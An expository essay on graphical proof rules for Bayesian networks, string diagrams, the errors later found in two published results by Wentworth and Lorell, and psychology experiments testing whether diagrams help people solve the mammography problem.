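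Each line of the proof is a graph. A step is valid if every distribution that satisfies the earlier graphs also satisfies the new one. Since one graph represents all the independences implied by d-separation, a single step can replace several uses of the semi-graphoid axioms. One reader, who had not used those axioms before, took two or three days to prove a version of Wentworth and Lorell's main result with them and got weaker error bounds. This is only one person's experience, with slightly different assumptions, but Larkin and Simon's theory predicts this kind of saving from diagrams.

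### Measuring how wrong a graph is

Real distributions seldom satisfy a graph exactly, so the rules also keep track of error. The measure is KL divergence, which compares a distribution P with a stand-in Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and it is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A graph's error is the value obtained when Q is the product given by the graph's factorization, with the conditional probabilities taken from P.

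Suppose someone welds two fair coins together so that they always land alike. HH and TT each have probability 1/2. A graph with no arrow between the coins implies that they are independent, which gives each of these outcomes probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The graph's error is therefore 1/2 × log₂ 2 + 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is also the coins' mutual information. With an arrow between the coins, the error is zero.

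For larger graphs, the error is a sum with one term for each variable. If the variables are ordered with parents before children, each variable's term is the information that the earlier variables give about it beyond what its parents give. Most of the rules for combining errors come from this sum.

### Re-rooting a chain

A factory makes a widget in four stages, and a fault at one stage can cause faults at the next. If each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, the widget's states satisfy X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄. The re-rooting rule allows any variable in the chain to be the starting point. Reversing the first arrow turns the chain into an equivalent fork and moves the root from X₁ to X₂. Reversing the second gives X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ → X₄. The product of the diagram's factors has the same value before and after, so the error doesn't change.

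The backward arrows correspond to a different way of simulating the factory, not to faults travelling back in time. In this simulation, a programmer samples the state after stage three, works backwards to the likely earlier states, and then samples stage four.

### The Frankenstein rule

Contraction showed that the chain X → Y → Z and the collider X → Z ← Y together make X independent of both Y and Z. The Frankenstein rule gives the same result by combining parts of the two graphs into a new one. The new graph takes Y's incoming arrows from the collider, where Y has none, and Z's incoming arrows from the chain, where Z's only parent is Y. It therefore has a single arrow, from Y to Z, and X is unconnected.

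The rule requires an ordering of the variables in which no arrow of either graph points backwards. Here X, Y, Z is such an ordering. Any joint distribution equals

P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X, Y)

and each graph provides permission to shorten some of these factors. The collider shortens P(Y | X) to P(Y), and the chain shortens P(Z | X, Y) to P(Z | Y). Because each replacement concerns a different factor, both can be made at once.

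The rule fails when the graphs have no shared ordering. Every distribution of two variables satisfies both X → Y and Y → X. Taking X's incoming arrows from the first graph and Y's from the second gives a graph with no arrows, which would imply that any two variables are independent. For the welded coins, that conclusion has an error of 1 bit.

The simplest version of the rule adds the errors. If the chain holds to within 0.02 bits and the collider to within 0.03, the new graph holds to within 0.05. This sum can overstate the error. With the two fair coins and their exclusive-or, for example, any two of the bits determine the third, so a graph that separates one bit from the other two has an error of 1 bit. Combining the three such graphs into one with no arrows gives a bound of 3 bits, but the true error is 1 bit. johnswentworth and Lorell also give a tighter version, which counts, for each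 variable, only the error term from the graph that supplied its arrows.

### Stitching two models together

Two people sometimes model different parts of the same system. A heating engineer describes a thermostat as T → S → R, where T is the thermometer reading, S the thermostat's internal setting and R the radiator's output. An accountant who knows nothing about the setting has T → R → F, where F is the fuel used. The stitching rule combines the two diagrams into T → S → R → F.

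As in the Frankenstein rule, each variable takes its arrows from one of the two models, and all the arrows must fit a common ordering. S and F each appear in only one model. R appears in both, and takes its arrow from the engineer's model because its parent there, S, is missing from the accountant's. The rule doesn't cover a shared variable that has, in each model, a parent missing from the other.

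It also needs a third graph, in which S and F are independent given T and R. To see why, let X and Y be two fair coins and Z their exclusive-or. One model covers X and Y, the other covers Y and Z, and both correctly contain no arrows. Stitching them together would make all three variables independent, which also requires X and Z to be independent given Y. That assumption is wrong by 1 bit. The error of a stitched graph is at most the sum of the errors of the two models and the third graph, so the bound here is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which equals the true error.

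### Deductions from a single graph

johnswentworth and Lorell call the simpler deductions bookkeeping. For example, anyone may add an arrow that doesn't create a loop, or merge two variables into one, again without creating a loop. Wentworth later replaced the separate bookkeeping rules with one theorem: if every distribution that satisfies graph G₁ also satisfies graph G₂, then for any distribution the error of G₂ is no larger than the error of G₁.

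To prove this, let Q be the product of P's conditional probabilities according to G₁. Q satisfies G₁, and therefore also G₂. Among distributions that satisfy G₂, the closest to P in KL divergence is the corresponding product for G₂. The error of G₂ is the divergence from P to that closest distribution, so it can't exceed the divergence from P to Q, which is the error of G₁.

The step about the closest distribution is useful by itself. For example, someone might model repeated rolls of a die as fair and independent when the die is slightly biased and its rolls are slightly correlated. If the KL divergence from the real distribution to the model is at most ε, the real rolls are independent to within ε.

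### A complete proof

The proof that motivated the rules is about two summaries of the same observations. Ten thermometers in a room give readings X₁ to X₁₀. M is the actual temperature, and the thermometers' errors are independent given M. N records whether most readings are above 20 degrees, and any nine readings give almost as much information about N as all ten. M and N are related only through the readings. The claim is that the readings are independent of N given M.

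For each reading Xᵢ, call the other nine "rest".

| Line | Graph | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xᵢ ← M → rest | Assumption about M |
| 2 | Xᵢ → rest → N | Assumption about N |
| 3 | M ← all readings → N | Assumption that only the readings connect M and N |
| 4 | Xᵢ ← M → rest → N | Stitching, from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Line 4 with an extra arrow M → N | Bookkeeping |
| 6 | N → M → Xᵢ, with arrows from N and M to rest | Reordering N, M and rest |
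| 7 | N → M → each reading | Frankenstein rule, using line 6 for all ten readings |

Each reading's arrow in line 7 comes from the version of line 6 in which that reading is Xᵢ. The only parent of Xᵢ in line 6 is M, so line 7 has no arrow directly from N to any reading.

The errors can be tracked through the same steps as the proof. If every assumption holds to within 0.01 bits, each version of line 4 holds to within 0.03 bits. Lines 5 and 6 add no error, and combining ten graphs in line 7 gives a bound of 0.3 bits. Because the bound grows with the number of readings, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggests grouping observations, for instance treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

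The same paper proves a related theorem and applies it to a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. According to the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. This bound is twice 0.058 because the theorem counts the same error for both batches, although the first batch determines its own majority exactly. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

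Some of the notation takes practice. Wentworth and Lorell draw Y ← X → Y, with two copies of the same variable, to express that X determines Y. The diagram means that the two copies are independent given X, which is possible only if X leaves no uncertainty about Y. Readers who haven't seen this explained may well take the repeated letter for a misprint.

### String diagrams

In these proofs a picture abbreviates a product, and the justification for each rule is in ordinary algebra. String diagrams make the calculation itself a drawing. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, draw each variable as a wire and each set of conditional probabilities as a box. A box is also a matrix whose columns each add up to 1. For the mammogram it is

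| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| Negative | 0.20 | 0.904 |

A box with no input holds the base rates, 0.01 and 0.99. Joining its output wire to the mammogram box means multiplying their matrices, which gives the overall probabilities of a positive and a negative test. Boxes side by side represent independent processes. A dot where a wire splits copies the wire's value, so cancer status can go into two mammogram boxes and also remain an output. Ending a wire in a dot discards its variable by summing the probabilities over that variable's values.

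If a box's only output ends in such a dot, we can erase the box and end its inputs in dots instead. This rule represents the fact that the probabilities of a positive and a negative test add up to 1. For two mammograms, if we ignore the second result, we erase its box and are left with the diagram for one mammogram. In symbols, we would write a sum over T₂ and then simplify it.

Jacobs and colleagues treat the drawings as a language and the matrices as its meaning. They prove that the Bayes nets on a given graph correspond one-to-one with the ways of assigning matrices to its boxes that respect joining, copying and ignoring. Sliding a box or uncrossing two wires therefore doesn't change the resulting probabilities, as long as the connections stay the same. The last step of one of their proofs is "just diagram deformation" together with the rules for copying and ignoring.

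That proof is about removing one box from a diagram, which leaves a piece with a gap. They use this step on an invented example about smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer. In the data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers have cancer, but a hidden factor may affect both smoking and cancer. To represent a trial that assigns smoking at random, they cut the wire into the smoking box. Under the assumptions in their diagram, the cancer rates in the trial would be 54% for smokers and 25% for non-smokers. The cut shows which calculation to do, and the calculation itself is done with matrix arithmetic.

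### What remains of the contrast with algebra

String diagrams can prove an answer, as algebra does, rather than only suggest one, because redrawing them is an exact operation with fixed rules, just like moving a term across an equals sign. A formula has to repeat the letter T wherever the test result matters, while a diagram shows it as a single wire, as Larkin and Simon's drawing of the pulleys showed each rope once.

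Symbols are still better for some tasks. Jacobs and colleagues redraw diagrams to show that their decomposition exists, but they write out the matrix entries to show that it is unique, because that argument involves dividing by numbers that can't be zero.

Redrawing a string diagram produces an equal diagram, so the step is valid in both directions, whereas adding an arrow to a Bayes net is valid in only one. The new graph implies fewer independences than the original. Someone who treats the two graphs as equal may later remove the arrow and claim an independence that nobody has established.

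Diagrams and algebra still differ in how much work they take and in which mistakes are easy to make. Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor johnswentworth and Lorell tested whether people make fewer mistakes with their notation.

### Kosoy's assessment and open questions

In a review posted under johnswentworth and Lorell's rules, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the underlying mathematical question natural and interesting. She found some of the rules quite non-obvious and noted that they had concrete uses in the pair's research. She also asked whether anyone could classify all such rules, and whether they follow from the general theory of string diagrams.

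Kosoy suggested making the question about classification precise by asking how hard it is to compute whether some Bayes nets imply another. If a fixed set of moves generated every implication, and proofs never had to be too long, a computer could check a proposed proof quickly. Li's undecidability result rules out such a complete set of moves for exact implications between discrete variables. If one existed, a computer could try every possible proof while also searching for a counterexample. One search would eventually succeed, so the problem would be decidable. An incomplete set of moves can still be useful.

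The link to string diagrams is less settled. Kosoy wondered whether the rules hold in every Markov category, the general setting for probabilistic string diagrams that the mathematician Tobias Fritz developed. Some may hold for ordinary probabilities but not for everything that obeys the drawing rules. A commenter, Lorxus, reported deriving in this general setting the rule that variables are jointly independent if each is independent of all the others together. Lorxus did not expect the Frankenstein and stitching rules to follow as easily.

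### The reordering error

One of the original bookkeeping rules was wrong. It allowed any reordering of the variables in a complete subgraph, a group in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, as long as no loop appeared.

Suppose A, B and C all record the same toss of a fair coin. The graph A → B → C represents their distribution exactly. B and C form a complete subgraph, so the rule allows the arrow between them to be reversed, which gives A → B ← C. This new graph implies that A and C are independent, although they are always equal. HHH and TTT each have a true probability of 1/2, but the new graph gives each 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, so its error is 1 bit.

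In symbols, the valid way to reverse the arrow is

P(B | A) × P(C | B) = P(C | A) × P(B | A, C)

and the faulty rule replaces P(C | A) with P(C). The correct graph therefore needs an additional arrow from A to C. Someone writing out the factors has to decide what to put after the bar in P(C | …), and may notice that A belongs there. Someone editing the drawing turns one arrow round, and nothing in the drawing marks the place where another arrow should go. The reversal does create a collider with unconnected parents, so a reader who checks for Markov equivalence will catch it.

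If no arrows enter the group, reordering is safe, because the group's factors multiply to an ordinary joint probability that can be split in any order. In line 6 of the thermometer proof, no arrow enters the group of N, M and rest, so the proof is still valid. johnswentworth and Lorell marked the rule as wrong and noted this exception. The faulty step doesn't follow from the later bookkeeping theorem, which applies only when every distribution that satisfies the old graph also satisfies the new one. The three equal coins satisfy the old graph but not the new one.

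### The resampling theorem

Two years later a mistake turned up in a different part of their work. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents a theorem about two observations, X₁ and X₂, that contain almost the same information about a variable L, meaning that the graphs X₁ → X₂ → L and X₂ → X₁ → L both hold to within ε. The theorem replaces L with L′, which is drawn at random using only the probabilities of L given X₂. The graph X₁ → X₂ → L′ then holds exactly by construction, and the theorem stated that X₂ → X₁ → L′ holds to within 9ε.

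The statement was in diagrams, but the proof was mostly symbolic and had three parts.

1. Replace L with a variable that equals L with some probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p, so a bound that holds for very small errors holds for all of them.
2. For very small errors, replace KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes.
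3. Hellinger distance behaves like ordinary distance. Three steps, each at most √(ε/2) long, lead from one end of the comparison to the other, so the total is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

While working through the proof for a research project, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that part 2 doesn't follow. It uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its first few terms. The approximation is accurate only if the ratio of P to Q is close to 1, but the scaling in part 1 shrinks P and Q together and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose there are two outcomes, and P gives the first a probability of 0.4 while Q gives it 0.1. Scaling both by a thousandth gives 0.0004 and 0.0001, but P is still four times Q, and the approximation stays about 21% too low however far the scaling goes.

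They also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which the error is more than ten times ε, and later one in which the ratio of the error to ε grows without limit. Replacing 9 with a larger constant would therefore not have made the theorem true.

The failure appears in an example with two sensors, X₁ and X₂, that each show red or green. In two million readings, both are red 999,999 times and both are green a million times. In the one remaining reading, X₁ is green and X₂ is red. A light, L, comes on half the time when X₁ is red and never when it is green. X₂ → X₁ → L holds exactly, and X₁ → X₂ → L has an error of about 0.5 millionths of a bit, so the theorem allows an error of up to 4.5 millionths after resampling.

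The new light, L′, depends on X₂, so it can come on in the odd reading even though X₁ is green. Someone who knows only that X₁ is green gives this a probability of one in two million. KL divergence penalises such surprises heavily, and the error of X₂ → X₁ → L′ comes to about 5.1 millionths of a bit. The rarer the disagreement between the sensors, the further the ratio rises above 9. (The theorem assumes that no combination has probability zero, but giving the impossible ones minute probabilities hardly changes these figures.)

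### How the mistakes came to light

In both cases a reader found the problem by trying to use or rebuild a proof. A reader named Oli asked why the thermometer argument needed the assumption that only the readings connect M and N, and gave a graphical proof that did not use it. Wentworth answered with a counterexample built from strings of bits. A simpler counterexample of the same kind takes X₁, X₂ and M to be independent fair coins and N to be the exclusive-or of M and X₁. The remaining assumptions hold, but anyone who knows M can work out X₁ from N. Wentworth traced the failure to a reordering step. Oli pointed out that the published rule allowed this step, and Wentworth agreed that the rule was wrong.

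Gillen had earlier commented that part 1 of the resampling theorem felt like magic and made him suspicious, while everything else made sense. Part 1 is correct, but using it together with part 2 causes the problem. johnswentworth and Lorell had searched numerically for the worst case and found errors up to about 8ε, which seemed to support the bound.

Other searches did produce violations, with nearly all the probability on one outcome. Lorell and Wentworth took these for numerical error. The pair who found the flaw did too at first, and one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. It was reasonable to suspect rounding error, because computers handle extremely small probabilities badly. Software that calculates with symbols instead of rounded decimals then confirmed the violation, although it too sometimes lost precision without warning.

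As these two cases show, a short drawing can hide a missing condition, and a page of symbols an invalid limit. A small counterexample is useful in either notation. Three equal coins, for example, refute a general rule that looks plausible. The cases don't show how often diagrams or symbols lead to errors, because nobody has counted the correct steps of each kind and there may be other mistakes that no reader has found.

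### A proof with a different measure of error

In October 2025 Lorell published a replacement that uses Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares P and Q with their average, A, instead of directly with each other:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ A) + ½ D(Q ‖ A)

The average is never less than half of either distribution, so the extra surprise from any single outcome is at most one bit. The square root of the measure also obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from P to R is never longer than the distance through Q. The replacement can therefore use the geometry of part 3 without the faulty approximation in part 2.

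If the errors of the two original graphs are ε₁ and ε₂, and L′ depends on the observation whose graph has error ε₁, the other graph holds for L′ to within (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both errors equal ε, this is 9ε again. For the two sensors, the figures in millionths of a bit are:

| | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Error of X₁ → X₂ → L | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Error of X₂ → X₁ → L′ | 5.1 | 0.28 |
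| Ratio | 10.2 | 1.8 |

Making the disagreement rarer raises the ratio in the KL column but leaves the ratio in the other column at 1.8. A reader who ran a computer search for counterexamples to the new theorem found none, but admitted they had not read the code.

Switching from KL divergence to Jensen–Shannon divergence makes the new theorem harder to combine with the older rules. The Frankenstein rule adds up errors variable by variable, which works because KL divergence splits into one term for each variable, but Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't. A small KL error guarantees a small Jensen–Shannon error, but the reverse is false, so a proof can't apply the older rules directly to the new theorem's bound. Lorell was unsure whether to convert all the earlier work to the new measure.

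## Experiments that add a diagram to a Bayesian problem

Psychologists have often tested whether a diagram helps untrained people solve a problem such as the mammography one. They put a finished diagram beside the problem for some participants and compare how many people answer correctly with and without it. In some of these experiments a diagram doubled the share of correct answers, and in others it made hardly any difference. Nobody has measured whether graphical proofs help experts avoid mistakes, which is a more complex case.

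### Percentages against counts

The number format makes a large difference even without a diagram. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 15 problems with both probabilities and natural frequencies. According to Binder and colleagues, the share of correct answers rose from between 10% and 20% with probabilities to about 50% with natural frequencies. The average over many experiments is lower. *How to Improve Performance in Bayesian Inference Tasks* (Böcherer-Linder and Eichler, 2019) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) in which natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%.

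Rewriting a problem in counts saves the solver some steps. It also usually changes the answer line from "___ %" to "___ out of ___", so someone who has found the 80 and the 1,030 can write them down without dividing. Comparing the standard percentage and count versions can't separate these two effects. About three quarters of people still get the count version wrong, so a diagram could help many of them.

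### A tree or a table beside the text

Researchers had long used trees and 2×2 tables to explain Bayesian problems to one another, but Binder and colleagues found that nobody had tested these diagrams, with numbers filled in, on people with no training. They recruited 259 pupils aged 16 to 18 from two academic secondary schools in Bavaria. Each pupil solved the mammography problem and a problem about an economics course, one in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies. The pupils had no time limit and took about 20 minutes to solve both problems.

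In the economics problem, 325 of 1,000 students take the course. Of these, 208 are career-oriented, as are 405 of the other 675. The question is how many of the career-oriented students take economics, and the answer is 208 out of 613, or 34%.

Averaged over both problems, the shares of correct answers were:

| | Text alone | Text with a tree or table |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 2% | 6% |
| Natural frequencies | 26% | 51% |

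Adding a diagram raised the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points for counts and 4 for probabilities, but the odds of a correct answer rose about threefold in both formats. The statistical analysis found no significant evidence that the benefit of a diagram depended on the number format, though it had little chance of detecting a difference with so few correct answers in the probability row. A teacher may still care more about the percentage points, because about 94% of these pupils did not find the right answer with a probability tree, the kind of diagram that textbooks print.

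Familiarity doesn't explain the pattern. The pupils had seen probability trees at school, and tables in both formats, but never a tree with natural frequencies. The frequency diagrams added only two counts that the text had left out (the women who test negative, 20 with cancer and 8,950 without), and neither helps answer the question. The rise from 26% to 51% therefore seems to come from how the numbers were arranged.

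The results for the probability table are harder to explain. Pupils have to work out 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.5), which takes the same steps as 80 / (80 + 950) in the table of counts, so fewer steps can't be the whole reason counts are easier. Pupils may have had difficulty because the text gave a rate of 80% while the table showed a joint probability of 0.8%, and they first had to work out how the two were related.

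Pupils appeared to do equally well with trees and tables. This counts against the prediction, drawn from Larkin and Simon, that a table should work better than a tree. But the pupils were spread over twelve versions, with about 43 answers for each, too few to detect a moderate difference.

The pupils also did better on the economics problem (30% correct overall) than on the mammography problem (16%). The answer to the economics problem is unsurprising because it is close to the base rate of 32.5%, but few people expect the probability of cancer to be below 10% after a positive mammogram.

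Binder and colleagues also describe experiments in which Friederichs and others used tree diagrams whose only number was an imaginary sample size. People who had percentages and such a tree did about as well as people who had natural frequencies and no picture. Perhaps the sample size prompted the people with percentages to work out the counts themselves.

### Pictures that made little difference

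*Assessing the Effect of Visualizations on Bayesian Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (Micallef, Dragicevic and Fekete, 2012) reviews several earlier experiments, which had mixed results, before reporting new ones. Sloman and colleagues gave people a problem in probabilities, and 12 of 25 solved it with an Euler diagram, compared with 5 of 25 without. Gary Brase used natural frequencies and found that 35% were correct both with and without an Euler diagram, while 48% were correct with an icon array. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that 76% were correct both with an icon array and with text alone.

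The diagrams in these experiments differed in more than type. Brase's Euler diagram was not drawn to scale, while his combination of circles and dots was, and in one comparison the number of dots didn't match the numbers in the problem. Most participants were university students, who are used to concentrating on questions a professor has set.

Micallef and colleagues drew six types of diagram using consistent rules and recruited 168 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Two of the diagrams used circles or ellipses with areas proportional to the numbers, one was an icon array, and three combined curves with dots. Each person solved three problems stated in natural frequencies, either with the same type of diagram each time or with text alone. With text alone, 6% of answers were correct, compared with 7% to 21% for the different diagrams.

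The main measure of error was the logarithm of the ratio of the answer to the correct probability, ignoring the sign. By this measure, an answer ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low. No two of the seven versions differed significantly, but each version had only 24 people, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement.

The follow-up was larger. It used only the mammography problem and the diagram that had done best, an Euler diagram filled with dots, with 120 people in each of four groups:

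| Version | Exact answers | Typical (median) error |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 3.3% | 7.8 times too high or too low |
| Text with the diagram | 5.0% | 7.8 times |
| The same, with instructions on which dots to compare | 5.0% | 7.8 times |
| Diagram, with the numbers removed from the text | 0.8% | 2.6 times |

Answering "10 out of 1,000", the base rate, produces an error of 7.8 times. Many of these participants apparently gave that answer, although the usual complaint about these problems is that people neglect the base rate.

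The diagram did change which mistakes people made. With text alone, some wrong answers were too high and others too low. With the diagram, fewer people gave answers around ten times too high, such as 80%, and more gave answers that were far too low. A drawing to scale shows that the true positives are a small part of all the positives, so a reader can reject 80% by looking, but looking is not enough to find the correct answer of 7.8%.

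The result in the last row of the table depends heavily on the measure. Without numbers in the text, only one person out of 120 got the exact answer, by marking dots on a screenshot. By that measure, which most experiments use, this was the worst of the four versions. But the estimates were much closer to the correct answer, typically around 3% or 20% instead of 1% or 60%. Micallef and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is more useful than a wrong calculation for many real decisions.

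Participants' impressions were unreliable. Of the 53 participants in the first experiment who answered a later questionnaire, 89% said they had used the diagram at least somewhat, and most thought it had helped. Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

### Numbers that the diagram supplies

A finished diagram often contains counts that the text leaves out, so it may help simply because part of the arithmetic is already done. Khan, Breslav and colleagues tested this in *Benefits of Visualization in the Mammography Problem* with 700 people from the same website, about 100 for each of seven versions. One version had the ordinary text in natural frequencies. Another added a plain list of all the counts, including the 103 women who test positive. The other five showed the same counts in a diagram. One was a Sankey diagram, in which bands split and join, and each band's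 width shows how many people it represents.

The correct answer was 8 out of 103.

| Version | Both numbers correct | 8 correct | 103 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 4% | 27% | 4% |
| Text with a list of counts | 17% | 37% | 19% |
| Icon array | 20% | 39% | 22% |
| Double tree | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| Flowchart | 18% | 37% | 23% |
| Euler diagram with dots | 13% | 34% | 17% |
| Sankey diagram | 10% | 31% | 13% |

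Every diagram did better than the ordinary text, but none did measurably better than the list. Performance rose from 4% with the text to 20% with the double tree, but the list produced most of that gain without a diagram. Without the list for comparison, the rise would have looked like strong evidence for diagrams. With 100 people in a group, though, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of five or even ten points for the best diagrams over the list.

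Completeness can't explain the benefit to the pupils in Bavaria, whose diagrams did not supply the total they needed. It may explain part of the benefit in other experiments, and it makes any comparison between an ordinary tree and a double tree ambiguous.

More surprisingly, four fifths of people failed even with the best diagrams, which put both numbers in front of them. Of all the participants, 44% gave 1,000, the whole population, as the second number, including about half of those who had correctly written 8 as the first. Khan and colleagues suspect that many thought the blank after "out of" asked for the total number of women. If so, a clearer picture of the women would not have corrected their misreading of the question.

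### The wording of the question

Ottley, Peck and colleagues, in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, tested whether the way a question is asked affects accuracy. They gave 100 people from Mechanical Turk one of three texts, all without a picture. The original text asked about "a new representative sample" of women with positive mammograms and required an answer in the form "___ out of ___". Only 5.4% answered correctly. A second group read the same facts but was asked separately how many of 1,000 people will test positive and how many of those actually have the disease. In this group, 26.7% answered correctly.

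A third text kept the pair of questions, replaced breast cancer with an invented "Disease X", and stated how many people in each group test negative. With this version, 42.4% of participants answered correctly. The third text made several changes at once, and its result did not differ significantly from the second text's, so the experiment shows a separate effect only for the pair of questions.

Splitting the question clarifies what "out of" means, but it also prompts people to find the total number of positive tests first, the step most of them miss. Someone who considers choosing the right total central to Bayesian reasoning could object that the experimenter has done it for them. A defender could reply that the solver still has to add 8 and 95, and that a test of understanding shouldn't depend on guessing what a blank means.

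The result also bears on why the pupils' and online participants' results conflict. Wording explains more of the online participants' low scores than carelessness does. They spent about two minutes on each problem, compared with about ten for the pupils, but similar participants' scores rose from 5% to 42% without any change in pay or setting. The pupils were asked how many of the women with a positive result at a routine screening have breast cancer, which identifies the relevant group much more directly than the wording about a new sample did.

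Screen layout may also matter. With the Euler diagram with dots, Micallef and colleagues got 5% exact answers and Khan and colleagues got 13%. Khan and colleagues had designed their page so that nobody needed to scroll between the text and the picture, and they think scrolling probably caused the lower figure.

Using the improved wording, Ottley and colleagues ran a second experiment to test what a picture would add. In the problem, 6 of 100 people have a disease. Four of those 6 test positive, as do 16 of the other 94, so the correct answers are that 20 people test positive and 4 of them have the disease. Text alone produced 51% correct answers. An icon array with no description of the numbers and two longer texts, one indented like an outline, each produced between 71% and 77%. Adding the icon array to the ordinary text made no significant difference, and neither did a "storyboard" that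 introduced text and picture one step at a time (49%).

Both longer texts, however, stated that "20 people will test positive" and that 4 of them have the disease, so their readers only had to find the answers and copy them. The icon array was the more demanding test because its readers had to pick out the right figures, and its advantage over text was not statistically significant in the full sample.

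### Spatial ability and working memory

Some people can benefit even when the result for the whole sample doesn't show it. Ottley and colleagues measured spatial ability with a paper-folding test, in which people see a hole punched through a folded sheet and work out where the holes will be once it is unfolded. People who scored in the upper half solved the Disease X problem 79% of the time, compared with 47% for those in the lower half.

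In the upper half, 96% of answers were correct with the icon array alone, and 90% and 100% with the two longer texts, all significantly more than with the ordinary text. These people did worse with the text and picture combined than with either the picture or a longer text alone. In the lower half, no version was significantly better than another. A picture meant to help people who struggle with the problem may therefore mostly help those who are already good at such tasks.

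One explanation is that readers with high spatial ability overloaded themselves by trying to match every sentence with part of the picture, while the others used either the text or the picture, whichever they found easier, but nobody observed this directly. Micallef and colleagues had used the same folding test and found almost no relation between spatial ability and error, but so few of their participants came close to the right answer that a relation would have been hard to detect.

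Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, looked instead at working memory, people's limited capacity to hold information while using it. They measured it by asking people to remember a series of pictures while checking simple sums. They then compared text, an icon array, and the two together, using the Disease X problem and the pair of questions. The analysis covered 299 people, some of whom did an extra memory task while solving the problem.

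Among participants without the extra task, 32% were correct with text, 43% with the icon array and 49% with both. These differences were not significant, but errors were smaller in both versions with the icon array. People with low working memory made smaller errors with the icon array than with text, while the format made no measurable difference for people with high working memory. The icon array seems to have helped the people who needed it most, which is the opposite of what the folding test suggested.

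The two findings are compatible if they concern different difficulties. A grid helps someone who can't hold the 4, the 16 and the 94 in mind, because they can look back and see them all. It helps less when someone has trouble telling which figures in the grid belong together, and a person can have either difficulty without the other.

Bancilhon and colleagues tried to test the role of memory more directly by having some people memorise a pattern of four dots while they solved the problem. If reading text takes more working memory than reading a picture, the extra load should have hurt readers of text most. But accuracy was about the same with the dots (42%) as without them (41%). The people given the extra task had better memories, which could have hidden an effect, so a second experiment gave each of 152 people one problem with the dots and one without. Again the dots made no difference.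 The task may have been too easy, and people working at home could have written the pattern down. The evidence linking pictures to memory therefore still comes from comparing different people, who may also differ in education or motivation.

In the second experiment, people did give exact answers more often with a picture. Without the dots, the share of exact answers was 22% with text alone, 47% with the icon array alone and 42% with both, and only the icon array alone was significantly better than text alone. With the dots, the shares were 26%, 42% and 52%, and only the combination was significantly better than text alone. The best format differed between the two cases, but text alone had the lowest share in both.

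An earlier eye-tracking study by Ottley and others may explain why combining text with a diagram has only a weak effect. According to Bancilhon and colleagues, people in that study found the relevant information more easily in a picture but took it in more easily from text. A reader who has both can find the information in the picture and take it in from the text, but first has to work out which parts correspond.

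### Diagrams that respond to the reader

Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021), in *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, added tick boxes to an icon array so that readers could hide any group they didn't need, which should help if the difficulty is matching the text to the picture. For example, hiding the people with negative tests left only the 20 with positive ones. Of 472 people, 53% were correct with the tick boxes and 57% with a fixed picture, which is no significant difference.

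More than half of the people who had the boxes never touched them. Those who did were correct 70% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. This difference is not good evidence that the boxes helped, because people who explore a diagram probably also put more effort into the problem.

A second experiment, with 1,980 people, tried other techniques, including labels that readers could drag onto the picture and text that highlighted the matching figures when the cursor passed over it. None produced significantly more correct answers than the fixed picture. Among people with high spatial ability, the highlighting seemed to lower the share of correct answers by between 9 and 30 points. But the second experiment did not test the fixed picture again. Mosca and colleagues reused the results from the first, whose participants had received higher basic pay and a page of instructions. Either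 difference could account for some of the gap.

The comparison between layouts is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to a layout. One layout put the figures for sick and healthy people in separate blocks, and another scattered them randomly over the grid. The figures and counts were the same in both, and only the visibility of the groups differed. People with low spatial ability did 4 to 18 points worse with the scattered figures, while the layout made no significant difference for people with high spatial ability.

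### Which property helps

Böcherer-Linder and Eichler tried to isolate the properties that make a diagram good. They randomly assigned 688 students training to teach in primary schools to one of five diagrams. Each student solved four problems, and had to use the diagram because it contained all the numbers except the size of the whole population. A short introduction explained how to read the diagram but not how to solve the problems. There was no group without a diagram because earlier studies had found each of the five helpful.

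| Diagram | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2×2 table | 69.0% |
| Icon array | 63.9% |
| Unit square | 56.5% |
| Double tree | 50.8% |
| Tree | 32.2% |

They had expected the unit square to outperform the table because its areas are drawn to scale, but it did significantly worse. Oldford and Cherry's case for the unit square rests largely on what its areas and edges show about dependence. In these problems, people had to form a fraction from two counts, and drawing the areas to scale had no apparent benefit for that task.

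The icon array did better than the unit square, so countable objects seemed to give a small advantage. The evidence is thin, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

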